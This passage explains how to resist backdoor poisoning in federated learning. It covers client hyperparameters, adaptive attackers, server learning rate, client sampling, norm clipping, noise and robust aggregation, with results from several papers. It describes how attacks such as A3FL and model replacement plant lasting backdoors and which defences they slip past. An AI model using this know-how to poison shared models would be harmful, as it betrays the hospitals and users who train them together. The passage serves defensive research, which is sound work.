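| Honest setting | Change | A3FL | Chameleon | DarkFed | FCBA | Lifespan | Main-task accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.05 → 0.5 | 4.3 | 51.8 | 41.3 | 32.3 | 87–100% | Little up to 0.2 |
| Local epochs | 2 → 20 | 13.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 | 27.3 | Over 91% | Under 3 points; FCBA up to 6.3 |
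| Batch size | 128 → 32 | 3.9 | 23.7 | 67.3 | Unclear | Over 70% | Under 1 point; a gain under FCBA |
| Momentum | 0.8 → 0.99 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 10.3 | 26.8 | 47–85% | Up to 24.8 points |
| Weight decay | 0.0001 → 0.001 | 1.8 | 4.7 | 14.5 | 9.9 | 62–100% | Up to 2.4 points; FCBA up to 6.2 |

Comparing the rows isn't a fair way to rank the settings, because the ranges differ in width. The learning rate, epochs and weight decay each change by a factor of ten, while the batch size changes by a factor of four.

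The lifespan percentages also don't show how long the backdoors originally lasted. In the learning-rate experiment, the success rates of Chameleon, DarkFed and FCBA after the attack never exceeded 18%, whatever learning rate the honest clients used, so their backdoors would have faded without any change of settings. A3FL is the most informative of the four attacks for an operator worried about lasting backdoors, and weight decay and batch size made the largest difference to its success rate after the attack.

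Lachnit and Karame pooled the results of these experiments in linear regressions, which estimate the effect of each of the honest clients' settings while holding the others fixed. The learning rate and number of local epochs had statistically significant effects on the success rate. After the attack, batch size and weight decay had significant effects as well, on both the success rate and lifespan. Batch size had the strongest association with lifespan, followed by weight decay.

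The regressions explain only 16% to 19% of the variation in the results, though the settings can still matter. The regressions leave out the type of attack and the attacker's own settings, both of which made a large difference in the experiments. An operator therefore can't predict how well a particular attack will work from the honest clients' settings alone.

Momentum had no statistically significant effect on any of the three measures. But Lachnit and Karame varied it in only one of the pooled experiments and left it at 0.9 in the others, so the regressions had little data on its effect. The direct comparison, in which lifespans fell by 47% to 85%, suggests that momentum does matter. A better reason to leave it at 0.9 is that changing it lowers accuracy.

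An operator can't add up the improvements in the table. With a constant gradient and no momentum, raising either the learning rate or the number of epochs tenfold makes a client move the model ten times as far. Raising both tenfold would move it a hundred times as far, which could easily make training diverge.

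## Choosing the settings together against an attacker who adapts

The effects of the clients' settings interact, so an operator has to test complete configurations, such as a learning rate of 0.15 with 10 local epochs and a batch size of 32. The tests must also account for an attacker who adapts to the settings. The server sends them to every client before training starts, so malicious clients can tune their own training accordingly.

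### The operator chooses first

The operator fixes one configuration without knowing which attack will come, or whether one will come at all. The attacker then chooses both the attack and its settings. The operator should therefore judge a configuration $h$ by the highest attack success rate (ASR) that any response $a$ can achieve:

$$\min_{h}\; \max_{a}\; \mathrm{ASR}(h, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_{\text{best}} - A(h) \le \epsilon$$

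Here $A(h)$ is the main-task accuracy under configuration $h$, $A_{\text{best}}$ is the highest accuracy the operator could get, and $\epsilon$ is the drop in accuracy the operator will accept. The operator can't test every response, so it has to use the highest success rate among those it has tested.

The attacker is also constrained, because the operator may notice if main-task accuracy falls too far. A careful attacker therefore accepts a lower success rate to keep the model accurate.

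Lachnit and Karame found that when honest clients used a learning rate of 0.1, the FCBA attack gained about 11 percentage points if the attacker chose its own rate instead of copying the honest clients' rate. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hammer and Anvil* that no defence against backdoors in federated learning has held up over time, especially against attackers who adapt.

### The Pareto frontier

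One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and attack success, and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. The four configurations below are invented.

| Configuration | Main-task accuracy | Attack success, attacker's settings fixed | Attack success, attacker re-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 85% | 90% |
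| B | 86% | 50% | 55% |
| C | 84% | 30% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 20% | 25% |

If the attacker's settings are fixed, all four configurations are on the frontier, because each loss of accuracy brings a lower success rate. If the attacker re-tunes, B dominates C because it is more accurate and harder to attack. An operator willing to lose 4 points of accuracy would choose C after testing only against the fixed attacker, and would then face a success rate of 70% instead of 55%.

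The frontier doesn't settle the choice between A, B and D. That depends on how much accuracy the operator is willing to lose.

### An earlier search, for centralised training

*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) presents a search of this kind for centralised training, where one party holds all the data but collected some of it from people it can't trust. Engineers already search for settings that make a model accurate, so the method adds resistance to backdoors as a second objective.

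They measure resistance by the resistance point, the share of the training data an attacker must poison to bring the backdoor's success rate halfway between its lowest and highest values. The engineer doesn't know which backdoor an attacker will use, so the search uses one that is especially easy to learn, triggered by a patch covering 5% of each input. A real attacker would have no reason to plant a backdoor with such a large trigger, because patches of that size can fool an unpoisoned model. Realistic backdoors should need more poisoned data than this one.

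The search first trains 99 models to find accurate settings, and measures their resistance point. It then poisons twice that share of the data and trains another 360 models with different settings. Some search software can handle only one objective, in which case the engineer can combine the two:

$$\max_h \; w\,A(h) - (1-w)\,\mathrm{ASR}(h)$$

With a weight $w$ of about 0.97, losing 3 points of accuracy counts as much as lowering the success rate from 100% to zero.

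On CIFAR-10, the resistant settings raised the resistance point from 0.006% to 0.032% of the training data, or from 3 images to 16, while accuracy fell from 89.3% to 86.5%. The resistance points of four more realistic backdoors rose by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. Across five datasets, resistance to the easy backdoor rose by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.3 points.

Larger gains cost much more. The table shows four configurations for CIFAR-10, with the resistance points converted to numbers of images.

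| Main-task accuracy | Poisoned images needed, easy backdoor | Poisoned images needed, one-pixel trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 89.3% | 3 | 95 |
| 87.2% | 8 | 290 |
| 74.5% | 28 | 890 |
| 46.9% | 312 | 4,705 |

The first 2 points of accuracy roughly triple the number of images the attacker needs. Tripling it again costs almost 13 points more.

Average accuracy can also hide a loss of accuracy on rare classes. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat pictures, leaving 500, the resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats. Settings that stop a model from learning a small group of poisoned examples can also stop it from learning a small group of genuine ones. Hospitals should therefore check accuracy on rare diagnoses separately before adopting such settings.

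They also ran a small federated test on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients. The share of malicious clients needed for the backdoor rose from 4% to 9%, and accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.4%. The search could also change the server's settings, so the clients' settings may account for only part of the improvement.

The attacker in that test controlled only the data, and its clients trained with the same settings as everyone else. Lachnit and Karame object that a malicious client in federated learning controls its own training and would re-tune its settings. Their own search therefore lets the attacker re-tune in response.

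### A search with attackers who respond

Lachnit and Karame varied the starting learning rate (0.1, 0.15 and 0.2), weight decay (0.0005 and 0.001), number of local epochs (10 and 20) and batch size (16 and 32), and kept momentum at 0.9. They tested the resulting 24 configurations with every pairing of the four attacks and five ways of combining updates (plain FedAvg and four robust aggregation rules), for a total of 480 cases. To save computation, they shortened the attack to 100 rounds and the training after it to 1,000.

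They searched in two ways. Grid search tried all 24 configurations. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm, repeatedly kept the best configurations, combined their values and made random changes. It found nearly the same configurations as grid search with about half the computation.

They also defined two adaptive attackers:

- The greedy attacker picks each of its settings separately, using the values that worked best in the earlier experiments with one setting at a time. This is cheap but ignores how the settings interact.
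- The stochastic attacker searches over all its settings together, which takes much more computation.

Each attacker comes in two versions. One aims only for a high success rate, while the other also tries to keep the loss of main-task accuracy within 5%.

Lachnit and Karame used the greedy attacker to choose among the configurations because it needed little computation and they considered it a close approximation of the stochastic attacker. The approximation is poor for A3FL when the server uses a robust aggregation rule. With the Bulyan rule and the configuration they recommended, the greedy attacker reached a success rate of 29.6%, but the stochastic attacker reached 86.6%. A search against a greedy attacker can therefore make a configuration look much safer than it is. An operator can use such a search to narrow down the candidates, but should test the best few again with an attacker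 that tunes its settings together.

### The recommended configuration

The search led Lachnit and Karame to recommend these settings for honest clients:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.15 at the start, multiplied by 0.999 after each round |
| Momentum | 0.9 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 |
| Local epochs | 10 |
| Batch size | 32 |

The next table compares these recommended settings with those in the original attack papers. The server uses plain FedAvg with no defence. Results for the recommended settings assume the stochastic attacker whose only goal is success.

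| Attack | Success, original | Success, recommended | Lifespan, original | Lifespan, recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3FL | 95.6% | 85.3% | 1,000 rounds | 3 rounds |
| Chameleon | 72.3% | 12.3% | 312 rounds | 0 rounds |
| DarkFed | 22.4% | 16.7% | 0 rounds | 0 rounds |
| FCBA | 52.6% | 3.4% | 237 rounds | 0 rounds |

The configuration works very well against Chameleon, reducing its success rate almost to the 10% expected from guessing. The result for A3FL is mixed. Its backdoor lasted only 3 rounds, or 14 when the attacker also protected main-task accuracy. Lachnit and Karame report the second figure as a 98.6% reduction from 1,000 rounds, but the original lifespan may have been longer because training ended at that point. During the attack, however, A3FL's success rate fell by only 10.3 points and stayed above 85%.

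These settings are therefore useful against A3FL only if the attacker leaves, or the operator expels it, before training ends. The malicious hospital in the earlier threat model stays to the end, so the finished model would probably still contain the backdoor. If the hospitals identified and removed the malicious member, a short period of further training would weaken the backdoor but might not eliminate it. A3FL's success rate after the attack ended was 23% under the recommended settings, compared with 74.5% under the original ones.

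FCBA's low success rate is misleading because the attack broke the model. Main-task accuracy during the attack was 11.6% under the recommended settings, compared with 63.3% under the original ones, and it recovered only to 71% afterwards. An attacker who wanted to ruin the model would have done better against the recommended settings.

Lachnit and Karame report that, with no defence, the recommended settings lower this attacker's success rate by 31.3 points on average, or by about 25 points if FCBA is excluded. The baseline also favours their configuration, because A3FL's original settings use a very low learning rate for honest clients. An operator who already uses a higher rate would probably gain less.

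The recommended settings lower main-task accuracy moderately, by at most 5 points under plain FedAvg when there is no attack. In the A3FL test with the attacker that protected main-task accuracy, accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

The recommended configuration may not be the best. Three of the four settings searched ended up at the edge of their ranges: the fewest epochs, the lowest weight decay and the larger batch size. A configuration with 5 epochs might resist attacks about as well with half the local work, but the search didn't include one.

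For a server with no defence, Lachnit and Karame found a better option within their own range. Lowering the learning rate to 0.1 and the batch size to 16 reduced the greedy attacker's average success rate by another 5.4 points and raised average main-task accuracy by 16.3 points. Accuracy rose so much because the greedy versions of DarkFed and FCBA had both reduced it to about 11% under the recommended settings. An operator using plain FedAvg should test these settings too.

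### The cost in computation

Lachnit and Karame state that their recommended settings add no computational overhead, because training needs fewer rounds. Training reached 80% accuracy in 164 rounds with these settings, compared with 247 with the settings most common in the attack papers. But the recommended settings also make each client pass over its data ten times per round instead of twice. The table gives the average work per client, assuming that each client takes part in a tenth of the rounds and holds 500 images.

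| | Common settings | Recommended settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to 80% accuracy | 247 | 164 |
| Rounds per client | 24.7 | 16.4 |
| Passes over local data per round | 2 | 10 |
| Passes over local data in total | 49 | 164 |
| Local steps in total | 346 | 2,460 |

Each client makes about 3.3 times as many passes over its data in total and takes about seven times as many steps, so the claim of no added computation is wrong for the clients, at least up to 80% accuracy. If the operator trains for a fixed number of rounds instead, the clients make five times as many passes.

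Using fewer rounds does reduce communication by a third. This may be worthwhile for hospitals with fast computers, which have to coordinate with each other in every round. It is less suitable for phones, because local training takes about five times as long per round and more phones would miss the deadline.

The search also requires many training runs, though the operator can do them before deployment. Testing 24 configurations against four attacks takes 96 runs for a single aggregation rule, and re-tuning the attacker adds more. The operator also needs data for these runs, and the results will be more reliable if those data resemble the clients'.

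### Accurate configurations that are easy to attack

Syros and colleagues instead looked for configurations that are accurate but vulnerable to their backdoor. They ran a grid search over the clients' learning rate, batch size and number of local epochs, with IID data, and kept the ten combinations with a main-task accuracy of at least 80% and an attack success rate above 85%.

Their results broadly agree with Lachnit and Karame's. Backdoors worked best with low learning rates, large batches and few local epochs. Seven of the ten vulnerable configurations used 2 epochs, and nine used a batch size of at least 128. Syros and colleagues suggest that longer local training fits each client's model more closely to its own data, which dilutes the backdoor when the server averages the updates.

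However, one of the ten configurations used the 10 local epochs that Lachnit and Karame recommend, and it is below three of the others in the table. The last column multiplies the learning rate by the number of local steps, assuming 1,000 images per client, as a rough measure of how far a client can move the model in one round, ignoring momentum.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Local epochs | Main-task accuracy | Attack success | Rate × steps |
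|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 128 | 2 | 85.1% | 96.5% | 0.7 |
| 0.01 | 64 | 2 | 87.0% | 93.9% | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 256 | 2 | 85.6% | 91.1% | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 256 | 10 | 88.0% | 85.6% | 0.3 |

The configuration with 10 epochs has such a low learning rate and large batches that its clients move the model no further than clients training for 2 epochs with smaller batches. An operator who copies only the 10 epochs could therefore end up with a vulnerable system. In Lachnit and Karame's recommended configuration, a client with 500 images takes 150 steps. The number of steps times the learning rate is 22.5 at the start and still about 8 after 1,000 rounds of decay.

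The product alone can't predict attack success. The first configuration in the table has both the highest product and the highest success rate. The malicious clients' own training and the randomness of small batches also affect the success rate.

The two groups got different results with high learning rates. Syros and colleagues found that a rate of 0.1 often greatly reduced both accuracy and attack success, and that combining high rates with many epochs harmed accuracy further. Lachnit and Karame started at 0.15 with 10 epochs and still reached about 85% accuracy. They used a much smaller network and lowered the rate after every round, which may explain the difference. An operator should therefore check that the recommended settings work with its own model.

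### Clients that can't use the same settings

Syros and colleagues argue that an operator can't always rely on one safe configuration. A device may not have enough memory for the prescribed batch size, or its owner may not accept ten epochs of training. They conclude that a defence should work across many configurations, and they designed their defence, DROP, to do this.

Letting each client use different settings risks making training fail, although it would leave an attacker no single configuration to respond to. Lachnit and Karame had each client draw its own values for all five settings at random. They tested A3FL and Chameleon, each under FedAvg and two robust aggregation rules, and training failed in four of the six runs. They attribute the failures to updates that differed too much from one another.

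These runs don't show how much variation a system can tolerate, because all five settings varied at once. The variation would be much smaller if, for example, a few older phones trained for 5 epochs while the rest trained for 10. An operator who expects this should test with the same mix of devices, first without an attacker to see whether training still converges, and then with one.

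## Setting the server's side: sampling, step size, clipping and noise

A malicious client can ignore the learning rate it receives, but it cannot control what the server does with its update. The server decides how many clients take part in each round, how far the model moves, how large an update may be, and how much noise to add. All four settings can limit poisoning, but using them this way somewhat reduces accuracy or slows training.

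### Server learning rate

The server learning rate multiplies honest and malicious contributions equally, so lowering it slows both the attack and the recovery. In the earlier example with one parameter, the honest clients' loss is lowest at 0 and the attacker's at 1. Malicious clients make up 10% of all clients, and honest clients train at a rate of 0.05. If malicious clients train at nine times that rate, the two groups' contributions balance when the parameter is 0.5.

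| Server learning rate | Parameter after 20 rounds of attack | After 300 rounds of attack | Rounds to halve it once the attacker leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 139 |

A server learning rate of 0.1 almost stops a short attack but makes little difference to a long one. After a long attack, honest clients need ten times as long to undo the damage.

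Dao and colleagues found the same pattern with BackFed, their benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 2,000 rounds without attackers, using 10 of 100 clients per round and non-IID data ($\alpha = 0.5$). An attacker controlling 10% of the clients then poisoned 20 of the 64 examples in each malicious batch for 300 rounds, and training continued for another 300 without the attacker. With a higher server learning rate, a backdoor with a fixed trigger took hold faster and reached a higher success rate, but it also faded faster. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor developed slowly and lasted longer.

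Dao and colleagues first recommended a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. A later version of their paper advises a low rate, combined with a large pool of clients from which the server selects only a few at a time. The low rate makes sense if the operator expects short attacks. It mainly delays the backdoor if a malicious hospital stays for the whole project, and it slows the clean-up if the other hospitals expel that member.

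A low rate also slows the main task. At 0.1, the model moves a tenth as far in each round, so training from scratch could take up to ten times as many rounds. A low rate alone doesn't protect against model replacement, because the attacker can enlarge its update to cancel the lower rate. The server also has to limit the length of updates.

The server can also set a separate learning rate for each parameter. In *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) have the server compare the signs of the clients' updates and reverse its step for any parameter on which too few clients agree. In two experiments, this lowered the attack success rate from 99.5% and 95% to zero, while accuracy fell by 3.3 and 0.7 percentage points. But when Dao and colleagues trained a model from scratch with this method and no attacker, it reached only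 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

### How many clients to sample

A large pool of clients helps against an attacker who controls a fixed number of them. For example, 100 hijacked phones are 1% of a pool of 10,000 but 0.1% of a pool of 100,000. The benefit disappears if the attacker's share stays the same as the pool grows, as it might with malware that spreads to new users.

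Selecting fewer clients from the same pool doesn't reduce the attacker's average influence. If 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious and the server picks 100 per round, about 65% of rounds include at least one malicious client, and each selected client has 1% of the weight. If the server picks only 10, about 10% of rounds include a malicious client, but each selected client has 10% of the weight. Honest clients then have more rounds between attacks to overwrite a backdoor, but each attack makes a larger change.

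Very small samples are also risky because malicious clients can form a majority by chance. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many clients the server needs to sample to avoid this, for untargeted attacks on a server that uses a robust aggregation rule. Such a rule can tolerate bad updates up to a limit, which is always less than half of the updates it receives. If even one round exceeds that limit, the attacker can control the result.

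Suppose a share $\alpha$ of all clients is malicious, training lasts $T$ rounds, and the operator wants malicious clients to stay within the rule's limit in every round with probability $p$. It is enough to sample

$$M_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(4\alpha(1-\alpha)\big)} \right\rceil + 2$$

clients per round, or all of them if the system has fewer. The brackets mean rounding up. Allouah and colleagues also give a second, usually larger number, beyond which sampling more clients reduces the lasting error by a constant factor at most. The table applies both formulas to 500 rounds and a probability of 99%.

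| Malicious share | Minimum clients per round | Little further gain beyond |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 3,664 |
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |

Even when few clients are malicious, the aggregation rule may have to tolerate a large share of bad updates, because a random sample can include a larger share of malicious clients than the whole pool does. In an experiment with 150 clients, 15 of them malicious, Allouah and colleagues sampled 26 per round and had to set the rule to tolerate 11 bad updates, or 42% of the sample. With 369 clients sampled per round from a larger pool, also 10% malicious, the rule would need to tolerate only about 18%.

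The formula's minimum sample size is cautious. When 30 of 150 clients were malicious, the formula gave a minimum of 57, but Allouah and colleagues' training failed only with samples of fewer than 30. The common research setup of sampling 10 clients per round from a pool of 100 is still risky by an exact calculation. If 10 of the 100 are malicious, the chance that they make up at least half of the sample in one or more of 500 rounds is about 29%. Sampling 21 clients removes this risk, because 10 malicious clients can't be half of 21.

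These results don't rule out the low selection rate that Dao and colleagues advise, because the minimum is a number of clients rather than a fraction of the pool. Gboard's Spanish model used at least 6,500 of about 4.2 million phones per round, or roughly 0.15%. A sample of 6,500 exceeds both minimums for a malicious share of 1%, even over the model's 1,900 rounds. With a pool of 100 clients, a server can't have both a low selection rate and a large sample.

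Larger samples need more communication. In McMahan and colleagues' test on sorted digits, raising the sample from 10 to 100 clients roughly halved the number of rounds but increased the total number of updates from 2,060 to 9,700.

### Local steps in the same theory

Allouah and colleagues' main result also covers the clients' local steps. If $q$ is the number of bad updates the rule tolerates and $K$ is the number of local steps, the remaining error is at most on the order of

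$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{MT}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + (1-r)\,\zeta^2\right)} \;+\; \frac{q}{M}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \zeta^2\right)$$

The error is the squared length of the gradient of the honest clients' average loss, which is zero when small steps can no longer reduce that loss. The term $\sigma^2$ measures the random variation between batches, and $\zeta^2$ measures how much honest clients' data differ. The ratio $r$ is the number of honest clients in the sample, taken as $M - q$, divided by the number of honest clients in the whole system. The formula leaves out some smaller terms. Its first term shrinks as training continues, but the second, which comes from the malicious clients, doesn't.

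More local steps reduce the lasting error by averaging out the variation between batches. For example, if $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\zeta^2 = 1$, the last bracket falls from 5 with one local step to 1.4 with ten and 1.04 with a hundred. It can't fall below 1 because extra steps don't average out differences between clients' data.

The result assumes that the loss is smooth, that $\sigma^2$ and $\zeta^2$ are bounded, that the server samples clients uniformly at random, and that the operator knows an upper bound on the number of malicious clients. The learning rates must also be small, and the clients' rate must shrink in proportion to $1/K$. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, raising $K$ from 5 to 35 while scaling the clients' rate this way improved accuracy against the stronger attacks.

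This differs from Lachnit and Karame's advice to train for more epochs at a fairly high learning rate, which is meant to make honest clients move the model further. Allouah and colleagues keep the distance about the same and make the direction of the movement more reliable. An operator who takes ten times as many steps without changing the learning rate therefore can't rely on their theory.

The theory also doesn't rule out backdoors. If honest clients have no triggered inputs in their data, their loss doesn't depend on how the model behaves on such inputs, so a model can minimise that loss and still contain a backdoor.

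### The time limit for a round

The server also decides how long to wait for updates. Dao and colleagues found that most backdoor attacks need so much training time and computation that a deadline could exclude them. But the deadline must leave enough time for slow honest clients, especially if they train for ten epochs. An attacker could also do much more before the deadline by moving the work from a phone to a faster computer.

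### Norm clipping

Norm clipping shortens every update that exceeds a bound $C$ and leaves its direction unchanged:

$$\mathrm{clip}(\Delta) = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right)$$

Here $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ is the update's length, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

Suppose ten clients with equal weight take part in a round. Nine honest updates have length 1 and point in the same direction, and one malicious update of length 20 points the opposite way. The server learning rate is 1.

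| Bound | Honest contribution | Malicious contribution | Movement of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | −2 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.4 |

Without clipping, the model moves in the attacker's direction. A clipping bound of 1 limits the attacker's update to a tenth of the total length of all updates, the same share as any other client's. Lowering the bound further shortens all the updates equally, so it only slows training, much like a lower server learning rate.

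If the honest updates pointed in independent directions, their average would have a length of only about 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the malicious update. Clipping therefore leaves the attacker with relatively more influence late in training, when honest updates partly cancel. The attacker can also keep sending updates, and at a bound of 1 it needs 20 rounds to contribute as much as one unclipped update would, if honest training removes none of that contribution in between.

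Clipping doesn't limit a client's weight, so an attacker can still gain influence by overstating how many examples it has. Dao and colleagues avoid this by giving every client equal weight, but then a client with ten examples counts as much as one with a thousand.

Early tests of clipping were encouraging. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested it in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. One malicious client took part in every round and tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy, but limits of 5 and 10 didn't stop it.

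Sun and colleagues made the test stricter by assuming that the attacker knew the bound and trained to stay within it. But honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s, which made this backdoor easier to resist than one with an artificial trigger.

Dao and colleagues later tested clipping against a wider range of attacks. Their handwriting dataset, FEMNIST, is naturally non-IID because each client holds one person's writing. The table shows average attack success over the attack's last 30 rounds.

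| Attack | CIFAR-10, averaging | CIFAR-10, clipping | Handwriting, averaging | Handwriting, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement in one round | 99.4% | 0.0% | 87.6% | 0.5% |
| Fixed trigger, many rounds | 58.2% | 48.9% | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Rare natural inputs, many rounds | 46.6% | 46.8% | 91.6% | 93.8% |
| A3FL, many rounds | 96.9% | 90.0% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| IBA, many rounds | 100% | 100% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

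Clipping defeats model replacement in a single round but hardly affects attacks that send ordinary-sized updates over many rounds. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out more generally, in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, that defences based on length rely on attackers changing the length of their updates.

Clipping had no consistent effect on how long backdoors lasted. With clipping, the fixed trigger's lifespan on CIFAR-10 fell from 263 rounds to 127, but A3FL's lifespan on the handwriting data rose from 40 to 78. Clipping may also have slowed honest clients' recovery on the handwriting data, but Dao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

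### How low the bound can go

The best bound depends on the model and its training settings, because an update's length grows with the number of parameters, the learning rate and the number of local steps. A bound of 3 can be strict in one system and too loose to help in another. *DOPA* (2025), for example, tests an attack against bounds of 1.0 and 0.1. Operators should measure honest updates in a simulation and then set the bound relative to their typical length. The bound that worked for Sun and colleagues was at least 1.5 times the length that 90% of honest updates stayed below.

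With non-IID data, honest updates can differ greatly in length. A hospital with unusual patients may send a long update because the shared model fits its data badly. A low clipping bound shortens that update the most, so the model learns less about those patients, and this may not show up in overall accuracy.

Published results don't establish a lowest safe clipping bound. In one of Ozdayi and colleagues' experiments, a bound of 0.25 lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 96.7%, but the backdoor's success rate stayed at 99.5%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that bounds low enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced main-task accuracy. In Dao and colleagues' test without an attacker, clipping reduced accuracy only from 74.8% to 73.3%.

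Centered clipping can use a lower bound without shortening every update. The server keeps a reference update $\bar{\Delta}$ based on earlier rounds and clips only each client's difference from it:

$$\bar{\Delta} + \min\left(1,\; \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta - \bar{\Delta} \rVert}\right)(\Delta - \bar{\Delta})$$

In the example above, suppose the reference equals the honest updates and the bound is 0.5. The honest updates stay at 1, and the server moves the malicious one from −20 to 0.5. The model then moves by 0.95, compared with 0.4 under ordinary clipping at the same bound. The method works less well when the reference is poor, either because honest clients' data differ greatly or because the attacker influenced earlier rounds.

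### Noise

After clipping, the server can add random noise $z$ to the average:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta_s\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k \in S_t} \mathrm{clip}(\Delta_k^t) + z\right)$$

The noise disturbs all the parameters. As with weight decay, honest training repairs the damage to the main task but does little to repair the backdoor.

Sun and colleagues found that a clipping bound of 5 didn't stop the attack on its own. Adding a small amount of noise weakened the backdoor further, with little loss of main-task accuracy. An operator can't copy the exact amount, because the paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance and a figure gives it as the standard deviation. If 0.025 was the variance, the standard deviation was about 0.16, about six times the value in the figure.

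Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) repeated and extended these experiments in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*. On Reddit comments, a clipping bound of 10 without noise reduced the success rates of three backdoors to 62%, 60% and 70%, and adding a little noise reduced the first two further, to 57% and 55%. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, noise lowered the rate from about 43% to 35%. These gains are small. Naseri and colleagues also concluded that so little noise does not give participants reasonable privacy protection.

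More noise reduced the attack's success further but also lowered accuracy further. When each client added enough noise for a privacy guarantee of $\varepsilon = 2.5$, one attack's success rate fell to 10%, compared with 14% for the weaker noise, but main-task accuracy fell to 67%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found that their attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise, as it still had a 25% success rate at a noise level of 0.1.

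### Why a privacy guarantee doesn't stop poisoning

A privacy guarantee limits the effect of one client, but an attacker may control many. Suppose a backdoor would appear in the finished model with a probability of 1% if the attacker's clients behaved honestly. Ignoring $\delta$, the definition of differential privacy limits the probability with $k$ malicious clients to

$$e^{k\varepsilon} \times 1\%$$

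At $\varepsilon = 1$, this limit is 2.7% for one malicious client and 55% for four. With five, it exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the attack's success rate. The same is true with only one malicious client at the $\varepsilon$ of about 9.4 for Gboard's Spanish model. The actual success rate may be much lower, but the operator would have to show this by testing.

An attack can also exceed the noise over time. Suppose each round's noise in the attacker's direction has a standard deviation five times as large as one malicious client's largest possible contribution. If the client contributes that much every round, its total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the standard deviation of the accumulated independent noise grows only with the square root. The attacker's total equals that standard deviation after 25 rounds and is twice as large after 100. This calculation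 ignores honest training, which would remove part of both.

If clients clip their own updates, a system can keep its privacy guarantee without limiting malicious updates. The guarantee for honest clients comes from their own clipping, which limits what the model can reveal about them, combined with the server's noise. A malicious client can skip the clipping, so the server has to clip updates itself or, if secure aggregation hides them, require proof that each one is within the length limit. Researchers are still studying attacks designed for differentially private systems, as in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026).

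### Larger honest steps under a clipping bound

Clipping seems to conflict with the advice to have honest clients take larger steps, because the bound limits their updates too. Lachnit and Karame tested four robust aggregation rules but not norm clipping, and Sun and colleagues varied the bound with a fixed client learning rate. Neither experiment varied both the bound and the learning rate, so the following reasoning goes beyond what they tested.

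Suppose again that nine honest updates point in the same direction, the bound is 1, and the attacker always sends an update of length 1.

| Honest length before clipping | Honest contribution | Malicious contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Larger updates from honest clients help until they reach the clipping bound, because the attacker can't respond by sending longer ones. Beyond the bound, a larger update doesn't increase the honest clients' contribution or speed up recovery after the attack. Higher learning rates and smaller batches might still help through their regularising effect, which doesn't depend only on the length of the update.

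The operator should choose the clients' training settings first, measure the length of honest updates under those settings, and set the bound near their typical length. A bound chosen for 14 local steps may be far too low for 150. A fixed bound may also become too high later in training, as the learning rate falls. With Lachnit and Karame's decay of 0.1% per round, honest updates of length 1 could shrink to about 0.37 after 1,000 rounds, while a bound still set at 1 would let the attacker send an update of length 1. Lowering the bound along with the learning rate would prevent this advantage.

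## Replacing the average with a robust aggregation rule

Under FedAvg, a client that chooses its own update can move the shared model anywhere, as model replacement shows. Giving clients different fixed weights doesn't solve this, because no linear combination of the updates can tolerate even one client that sends arbitrary values, according to a proof by Blanchard and colleagues cited in *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025). Norm clipping limits the damage by shortening long updates before the server averages them. A robust aggregation rule instead replaces the average with a calculation in which extreme updates have little or no effect on the result.

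These rules compare the clients' individual updates, so a server can't run them in their ordinary form if secure aggregation lets it see only the sum.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum on the same updates

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the clients' values for that parameter and takes the middle one.

The trimmed mean also sorts the values, but it discards the $q$ smallest and the $q$ largest and averages the rest. Here $q$ is the number of bad updates the operator wants to tolerate. With $M$ updates and $x_{(i)}$ as the $i$-th smallest value, the result is

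$$\frac{1}{M-2q}\sum_{i=q+1}^{M-q} x_{(i)}$$

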